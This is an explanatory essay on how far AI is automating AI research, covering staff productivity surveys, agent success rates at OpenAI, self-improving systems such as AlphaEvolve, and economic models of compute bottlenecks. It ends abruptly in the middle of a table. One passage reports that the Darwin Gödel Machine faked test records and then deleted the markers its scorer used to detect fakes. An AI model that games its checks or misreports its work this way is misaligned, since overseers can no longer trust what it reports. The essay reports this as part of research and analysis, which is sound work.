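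Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company based this on the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic has a reason to emphasise fast progress because it is about to sell shares, but the statement also commits it to expensive precautions.

### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

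People at Anthropic give far higher figures for their own productivity than METR gives for the company's progress:

| Date | What the figure describes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Productivity, in a survey of 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview, median of 130 employees | 4 times |
| April–June 2026 | Code per developer, compared with the time before coding agents | 8 times |
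| October 2026 | Productivity with the best internal model, average in informal Slack polls | 12 times |
| October 2026 | Pace at which the company's models improve, METR's estimate | 2 times |

METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Both figures could still be true, though. By Amdahl's law, if people did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45% took as long as before, research would be about twice as fast overall. The unchanged part might include waiting for training runs or agreeing on what to do next.

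People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) has since found that newer models probably do speed developers up, but this kind of trial has become less reliable, partly because many developers no longer want to do tasks without AI.

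Surveys can also go wrong by counting all extra output as progress. In Anthropic's 2025 staff study, employees said that 27% of the work Claude helped with would not have been done otherwise. According to Kawasaki's *Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*, some of that work was minor repairs that nobody had thought worth the time. Doing twice as many things does not produce twice as much value if the additions are mostly small conveniences. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

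A METR analysis from July 2026 tried to convert the code figure into research output. It assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and could use extra code in place of some other work. Under the simplest version, the gain is the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of time:

research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

If AI speeds up the writing of unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times as much research. It could fall further if AI writes longer code to do the same job. Even so, eight times as much code plausibly means two or three times as much research, assuming the rest of the work went no faster.

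Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such productivity claims more exactly. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy for everyone to lose AI but do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Many employees who answered "4x" may have been thinking only of their coding.

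OpenAI asked 101 research staff a question that is harder to answer carelessly. It asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, the agents make each person worth 1/0.6, or about 1.7, people. This is close to the figure for AI's effect at Anthropic, perhaps by coincidence, and far below 4 or 12. The answers are still hypothetical, since nobody actually had to give up colleagues or computing power.

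Anthropic relied largely on a weaker survey, of 16 staff, for its February 2026 judgement about the risks of automated research. METR reviewed the survey and thought it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

### What OpenAI gives its agents to do

When OpenAI said in September that it had an automated research intern, it was describing supervised work. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and declared success. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in more than half the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An intern can need frequent help and still be useful, so these interventions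 don't show that OpenAI missed its goal. The Rundown AI adds that the success charts left out cases with uncertain outcomes.

By November, the agents needed less help. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better models might not account for the whole increase. But if people gave agents harder tasks as the models improved, the figures would understate how much the models improved.

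These rates suggest that OpenAI's agents have a 50% chance of success on tasks of roughly two or three hours, while METR's time horizons now reach up to 27 hours. Naam, who criticizes benchmarks because of gaps like this, adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. Messier tasks explain some of the gap. METR's practice of timing people who are new to a project may also contribute, since newcomers take longer. OpenAI's researchers may also save time by interrupting agents that would eventually have succeeded.

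Success rates vary widely by type of work. The table groups them roughly by research phase, using figures from OpenAI, the Russian summary and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Phase | What agents do on their own | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Very little, since researchers rarely delegate high-level planning | Set priorities and decide whether to develop or release a system |
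| Design | Suggest ideas and changes | Supply most central ideas and plan experiments |
| Build | Complete 43% of infrastructure tasks, 29% of training and test environments, and 25% of code for running finished models | Correct mistakes and judge code quality |
| Run | Complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of launches | Start many of the runs |
| Analyze | Complete 58% of tasks | Judge what the results are worth |
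| Communicate | Complete 69% of tasks | Judge the quality of scientific writing |

AI companies still need human thinking for implementation. Agents fail more often at writing the code that runs a finished model than at analysis, even though writing that code is software engineering. One likely reason is that the code has to fit a large existing system and run very efficiently, so an agent can write something that works in a small test but is useless in practice. Building environments to train and test models is also difficult, and it is similar to designing good evaluations, which Wen and colleagues identified as the next bottleneck.

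The high figure for analysis covers only the analysis that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean that agents interpret research better than they program. Someone might ask an agent to plot the results of twenty runs and then interpret them without its help. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

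### Who had the ideas for the newest models?

OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the central ideas behind two recent models. Those working on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. They said they worked out some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026).

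Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the central ideas for both models. These are recollections, and people often remember their own contributions best. Ideas that emerge from a long conversation are also hard to attribute. But if agents had been producing many of the best ideas across the company, more researchers would probably have noticed.

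OpenAI's researchers generally think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions. One pretraining researcher agreed but had no confidence that this would last long. The change between the two models somewhat supports that doubt, though it came from only a few people in one area.

RAND, an American research organisation, found in October 2026 that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda. Companies could have undisclosed systems that do, but METR saw unreleased models and internal data at Anthropic and learned that AI mainly assisted people there.

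### Inability, distrust and choice

People might keep doing part of the research because AI can't do it, because they don't trust AI to do it, or because they want to stay in control. Only the first reason would show that AI lacks a necessary cognitive ability. Distrust could also reflect weak cognition, if the AI makes many mistakes, but people could also distrust a capable system if they had no good way to check its work.

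The best explanation for many of the failures in OpenAI's data is that the AI couldn't do the work. When a researcher asks an agent to write code and then has to take over, the failure can't be due to a refusal to delegate, though poor instructions or missing access may explain some of these cases.

Much of the shortage of AI ideas is probably also due to a lack of ability. Researchers can try a suggestion from Codex without giving up control of the project, and an experiment will often show whether the idea works. They already use agents all day, so they would have little reason to ignore a steady supply of excellent suggestions. A few good ideas could still get lost among hundreds of mediocre ones that nobody has time to read, but in that case the missing ability would be judgement, as two of Field and colleagues' interviewees suspected.

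Distrust played a larger part in what Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025. They preferred to give Claude tasks that were boring, low-risk or easy to check, and kept most design and planning for themselves. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. But the share using Claude daily for design and planning rose from 1% to 10% in six months, so staff were becoming more willing to delegate this work as the models improved.

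Companies also keep people in control deliberately. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and that development should depend on people keeping control. After a hacking incident in July that involved its agents and Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning work while it improved security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar call for a slowdown on 12 September, and that METR found Anthropic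 had sped up.

OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher, so its caution seems to be mostly about who makes the final decisions. That caution does little to explain why people still have most of the ideas.

A company could test this by reserving 1% of its experiment compute for agents that choose their own projects, while people keep the power to stop any run. After six months, it could compare how many useful improvements the agents and the human-led teams produced per chip-hour. If the agents did much worse, they would still lack research taste or something else that directing research requires. If they did as well and the company still refused to give them more compute, the more likely reason would be distrust or a wish for control.

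## Must the systems become more generally capable, or is narrow research skill enough?

A company whose agents lack research taste could try to build a model that is better at everything, or it could train one for AI research alone. If "generally capable" means good at many subjects, such as law and medicine, AI probably doesn't need to become more generally capable before it can direct its own research. But AI research itself involves many kinds of work, and a system that can do only some of them will still need people for the rest.

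### Improving AI by trial and error

Programs were improving parts of AI systems long before any program could be called generally capable. In 2017, for example, a Google program that could only search through possible network designs found an image classifier that beat the best ones people had designed.

Newer systems use a language model to suggest the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe one that Google DeepMind built. It works in a loop:

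1. A person supplies a program that works, however badly, and a scoring rule that a computer can apply.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a few earlier versions from its database and gives them to the language model with their scores.
3. The language model rewrites part of the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version, scores it and adds it to the database, then returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection. The language model supplies the mutations, and the scoring rule determines which ones spread.

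AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method that also extends to larger matrices, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own AI work. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. It also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% by speeding up one calculation by 23%. By Amdahl's law, that calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this was literally recursive self-improvement, but a 1% saving doesn't make the next version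 noticeably better at finding savings. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to help design its AI chips.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to an agent's own code. The name comes partly from a theoretical machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the 2025 system tests each change on coding problems instead.

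The program started with a simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it chose an agent from its archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent read the records of its test results, chose a new feature to add and wrote it into a copy of its code. Any copy that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

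After about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included a tool for editing a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. They also raised scores when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%.

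Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, but the archive kept them. The agents in the shadow evaluations did roughly the opposite when they dropped good ideas after one weak experiment. A simple rule, such as keeping low scorers, can apparently make up for some kinds of poor judgement.

### What people supplied

| People supplied | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
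|---|---|---|
| Goal | A different problem each time | A better coding agent |
| Scoring rule | A program that the user writes | Two public coding tests |
| Starting point | A simple working program | An agent with two tools |
| Language model | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Search procedure | The database and the rules for choosing from it | The archive and the rules for choosing from it |

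Setting the goal can take a lot of thought. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Google DeepMind, however, set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours.

A scoring rule can also reward the wrong thing. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote fake records of tests it had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that when the designers rewarded the system for doing this less, one version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect fakes. The designers caught this by reading the changes, but a system that directed its own research would have to notice such problems itself.

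The language model is probably the most important item on the list, and its abilities are broad. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, used small language models and needed millions of suggestions. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models and needs only thousands. Novikov's team found that AlphaEvolve's results improve as the language model improves.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tested a method that predicts which changes to an agent's code are worth trying. On Polyglot, it raised the score of an agent using GPT-4o from 22.0% to 28.4%, and of one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57.4% to 65.2%. The search for better code added 6 to 8 points, while switching to the newer model added 35. On an easier test, where the two models started with almost equal scores, the search added 4 to 6 points.

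The Darwin Gödel Machine could not make the larger kind of gain because it could not retrain its language model. Its designers left that for later because training is so expensive. These systems are good evidence that AI can improve AI components without understanding the whole field. But each relied on a language model that a company had trained on a huge range of text, so they are weak evidence that a system could do without broad ability.

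### Why more copies can't replace missing abilities

If a system does part of the research very cheaply, running more copies would eventually stop making up for the parts it doesn't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, explains why.

Standard economic models of research add up everyone's effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His model separates the tasks that only people can do from those that AI can also do, and it assumes that extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

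Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and AI can do half of the research tasks. The company first runs enough AI to equal another 100 researchers. The AI takes over its half of the tasks and the people move to the other half, so every task gets twice as much work as before and research output doubles. Then the company runs ten times as much AI. The automated tasks get ten times as much work, but the human-only tasks get no more, so output only slightly more than doubles again. Another tenfold increase in AI raises output by about a quarter.

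However many copies the company runs, output cannot pass a ceiling. Let *L* be the number of researchers, *a* the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less on another:

ceiling = *L* / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. With *L* at 100 and *a* at 0.5, the ceiling is 100 × 2^2.56, or about 590 researchers' worth of output. If extra work on one task could not make up at all for too little on another, σ would be 0 and the ceiling would be 200, the same as under Amdahl's law. The table applies his formula to larger amounts of AI labour. All figures are in researchers' worth of work and include the 100 people.

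| AI labour | Output if AI can do 50% of tasks | Output if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 550 | 6,800 |
| 100,000 | 580 | 21,000 |
| Unlimited | 590 | 37,000 |

If AI could do only half of research tasks, a company with 100,000 researchers' worth of AI would gain almost nothing from more copies, but it would gain enormously from AI that could do 90% of the tasks. A company with only 100 researchers' worth of AI would gain nothing from that wider ability, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

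Progress therefore accelerates in this model only if AI becomes both cheaper to run and able to do more. Good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than pay for the next. With the number of chips and researchers fixed, two conditions must hold:

- *Efficiency:* each doubling of research effort more than doubles the amount of AI labour the company gets from its chips.
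- *Capability:* each doubling of research effort more than doubles the ceiling set by the human-only tasks.

The company runs out of AI labour if its AI isn't efficient enough. If the AI isn't capable enough, human labour limits progress and slows it down, no matter how cheap the AI is.

Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI has grown about 2.5 times a year and research staff about 2.4 times. This means efficiency has doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff, just above the required threshold of 1. His figure for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold. When he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, both figures met the threshold in 49% of simulations. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, and capability alone in 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

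These results seem to suggest that efficiency is a bigger obstacle than ability, but in this model an AI also becomes more efficient when it gets better at a task it can already do. An AI that went from choosing experiments adequately to choosing them brilliantly would become more efficient without becoming more capable. Much of what other people call research taste therefore falls under efficiency, so the obstacle could still be a lack of good thinking.

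The capability estimate also depends on METR's time horizons. It assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that real research tasks vary in length the same way as 96 tasks from METR's tests. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This probably overstates how well AI can choose what to research. An AI that can write software for days without help might still choose badly between two projects, a decision an experienced researcher might make in an afternoon.

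The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and in it AI never takes over every task, but its main argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even "narrow" research skill has to cover many tasks, since Anthropic sorts its own work on models into 378 kinds. If AI can't do a few important ones, such as setting priorities, copies that are cheap to run and good at the others won't make up for it indefinitely.

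### Solving famous problems in mathematics

AI's recent results in mathematics are the best evidence that it can already think deeply enough for very hard research. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

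The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), specialists confirmed the next day that the proof was correct, although Alpöge admitted that he did not yet understand all of it.

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. So a person still chose the problem and the general direction.

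But Claude did more than routine work. Alpöge singled out one of Claude's suggestions as enough to astonish other mathematicians, in the announcement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that his first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was very different.

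If models can come up with surprising ideas in number theory, the lack of inventions in TasteVal probably has more to do with its short experiments than with a general lack of inventiveness.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He is right about the large part of AI research whose results a computer can score.

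A mathematician can let an AI try thousands of wrong proofs and lose only computing time, because the proof checker Lean will reject every one. Choosing a research direction is different, because a team rarely learns how another project would have turned out and can lose months to a bad choice.

Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. That weakness might not matter much for AI research, a good deal of which looks more like mathematics. But directing research has something in common with planning a wedding, because several people want different things, there isn't enough money for all of them, and nobody can write down exactly what success would look like.

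### Would skill at AI research spread to other fields?

An AI needs little knowledge of other fields to improve AI, so a lack of data from hospitals or law firms is a weak reason to think it can't direct AI research. But many people expect AI that improves itself to become excellent at everything else soon after, and that could take data from many fields.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, sets out the sceptical case:

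1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of people actually doing it. Training on this is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether it is getting better at the real thing. Some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a choice.

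Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most work by doing it in the real economy, which takes time. He points out that even in coding, maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that practised alone could therefore raise its score without becoming much more useful.

His third step is weaker than it sounds. People often become competent within months at jobs they have never done before, so an AI that learned as they do could manage with very little data in advance. Reed answers that nobody could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

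Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) replies that automated researchers could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than people do. The method would carry over to other fields even if the trained model did not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered each game. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. People can learn string theory using learning abilities that evolved on the savannah.

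These examples are good evidence that learning methods transfer, but only the human example shows that a method can transfer while needing little data. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, which was possible because it had the exact rules. Transformers needed large new datasets for images and sound. Forethought has stronger evidence when it cites people as proof that efficient learning is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes.

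Forethought also has a reasonable answer to the problem of testing. Automated researchers could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then try it on very different digital tasks, such as a large online game or a government's old IT system. If it worked there, it would probably work in many other places. The remaining data might not take long to collect. If employers agreed, 1,000 people in each job could together record about 300 years of work in four months.

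### Is the reply circular?

Forethought's reply assumes that AI has already taken over AI research. That AI then invents an efficient way to learn, which makes the shortage of data matter much less. This answers Reed's main claim, which is about what happens after AI can do the research. But it would be circular as an answer to someone who doubts that AI can get that far, because the AI that solves the data problem could not exist until the problem had been solved.

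Forethought concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few examples of good research taste, and what models learn by trial and error on one task still seems to transfer only weakly to others. If transfer stays weak, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

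The strongest case for narrow skill is that a company could train a system on AI research with today's inefficient learning methods and a great deal of specialised data. The company would need data for one field instead of thousands, and it already employs many of that field's experts and owns records of their work. On TasteVal's eight tasks, models have matched human experts without learning as efficiently as people do.

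Collecting the data could still be slow. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI laboratories, told Transformer that there are only so many top experts to hire, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". Reed told Transformer that too much of AI research depends on knowledge nobody has written down, or on studies nobody has done. These are reasons to expect a delay, probably a longer one for research taste than for coding, but not reasons to think the data can never exist.

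A system that reached expert level this way might not stay there. Today's models understand the transformer so well partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If an AI invented a replacement, it would have only a few papers of its own to learn from, which would not be enough for a model that learns slowly. It could then fall below human level on the method it had just created while remaining an expert on older ones. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". A narrow AI researcher would therefore still need one very general ability, the ability to understand something new from a small number of examples.

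Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because each new method would bring roughly the same handicap. For example, if three successive advances would otherwise take 10, 7 and 4.9 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 15, 10.5 and about 7.4 months, so progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. If each advance took the AI further from anything people had written about, and the three took 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times as long as they otherwise would, they would take 15, 15.8 and 16.5 months. Forethought thinks the handicap is more likely to disappear, since the automated researchers would be continually working on better ways to learn.

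## If research thinking became plentiful, would computing power hold progress back?

If a company built AI systems that thought about AI research as well as its best people, and could afford a great many copies, computing power would probably become the limiting input, because the company would still have to test its ideas on chips. This possibility is the strongest challenge to the view that cognition is the bottleneck. It concerns the pace of research once AI can direct it, and how serious it is depends on how well thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, which nobody has measured reliably.

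### Why good ideas still need chips

Researchers can often reject a bad idea just by thinking it through, but they usually need an experiment to show that an idea is good. Training adjusts billions of numbers that affect one another, and no theory reliably predicts the result. For example, a version of sparse attention might seem sound in theory but lose information that a model needs for long documents. To find out, researchers use chips to train one model with the change and another without it.

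*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went on final training runs. The other 90% went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. But OpenAI made that choice when expert thinking was scarce and expensive, and it might need fewer experiments if such thinking were plentiful.

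AI also needs chips to do the thinking. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Running agents may leave fewer chips for the experiments they propose.

### How well can thinking replace chips?

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula for how much a given mix of inputs produces. The usual one here is:

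R = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r)

*R* is research output, *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research thinking. The weight on computing power is *a*, which lies between 0 and 1. How easily one input can replace the other depends on *r*, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). As *r* approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes *K* to the power *a*, times *L* to the power 1 − *a*.

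If the elasticity of substitution between chips and research thinking is below 1, extra thinking soon adds little without more chips, just as extra drivers are of little use without more taxis. If it is above 1, plentiful thinking can largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Let *a* be 0.5, and let *K* and *L* both start at 1, so that *R* is 1 too. The company then gets ten times as much thinking but no more chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, and the formula gives:

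R = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

More thinking shrinks only the second term, while the first stays at 0.5, so output can never pass 2. The table compares this case with two higher elasticities. Its last two columns show how much more the company would gain if it then doubled one of its inputs.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | Highest possible output | Gain from doubling thinking again | Gain from doubling computing power |
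|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 5% | 83% |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit | 73% | 21% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, computing power has become the limiting input by a wide margin. At an elasticity of 2, thinking is still the limiting input, even though the company now has ten times as much of it.

The formula treats both inputs alike. At an elasticity of 0.5, giving the original researchers unlimited chips would also at most double their output. So if a low elasticity implies that AI researchers would soon run short of chips, it also implies that chips alone would do fairly little for a company short of good researchers.

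Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, reviews economists' estimates from other industries. Most imply that unlimited labour with fixed equipment would multiply output by between 2 and 100. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 6 times. An Epoch AI essay used that study to argue that compute could stop an intelligence explosion early.

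Davidson doubts that these figures carry over to AI research. Most come from places where the amount of labour per machine varied only about twofold, while automated research might increase the amount of thinking a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Estimates that cover longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. He thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times or higher.

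The five company researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 were less optimistic. With *a* at 0.5, their guesses of a 2- to 20-fold speed-up from 900 times as much thinking correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and about 0.93. But they were imagining copies with the same skills as existing staff. Davidson cites a separate survey about better thinking, in which eight AI researchers' median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

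The early stages of automation would provide little evidence of who is right. In the table, ten times as much thinking multiplies output by 1.8 to 4.3, but a thousand times as much would multiply it by 2, 32 or 266, depending on the elasticity. A company whose pace had doubled, as METR thinks Anthropic's has, could have any of these elasticities.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper compared with salaries, a company that can easily use chips in place of people will buy many more chips per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep roughly the same mix.

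They first counted computing power directly and got an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, if computing power became half as expensive relative to salaries, companies would use about six times as much of it per employee. Computing power and thinking would be good substitutes, so limited computing power would not cap progress if thinking became plentiful.

When they then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

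The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as if they were switching to the cheaper input. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something whose price is rising presumably can't do without it.

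The second estimate has a serious weakness, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always a third of the computing power a company used for training. As they point out, this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed. The one-third figure came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power went on experiments that year.

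The other data are rough too. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many salaries are estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

### Do useful experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Suppose a company has enough experiment compute for ten training runs the size of its largest model. A few years later it has four times as much experiment compute, but its largest model takes 20 times as much compute to train. It now has enough for only two runs of that size. But if its researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth that size, it has enough for 2,000. The main disagreement behind the two estimates is which of these numbers matters.

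There is good evidence that small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 improvements to the first stage of training used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds improvements that do not need much computing power, and notes that DeepSeek came close to the leading models despite restrictions on its hardware.

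But half of the improvements might not bring half of the progress. Barnett also found that the computing power used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations doubled each year. And an idea that takes little computing power to develop can take much more to test in a model thousands of times larger. For example, one of the methods that Anthropic's agents found on small models made no clear difference to a commercial model.

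Some ideas also look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large model. The transformer brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs, so a researcher who tested it only on tiny models might have moved on. Better thinking would help if it could identify such ideas in advance, but the researcher would need some reason to expect the gain to grow with scale.

Davidson offers a historical argument against the need for large experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer experiments of that size, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a strong argument against an elasticity of zero, because at that value no number of extra researchers could have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker against an elasticity of 0.7, because the number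 of researchers grew a lot over the same period and could have made up for some of the loss.

Past growth may also have made the researchers' job easier. Each time companies could train much larger models, researchers had a chance to find improvements that nobody could look for before. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where they had already found many of the easy improvements.

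### When each improvement makes the next one faster

Even with ample chips, progress could slow because good ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a condition for progress to keep accelerating if AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, AI software must improve enough to get more than twice as much useful thinking from the same chips.

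They illustrate this with one artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
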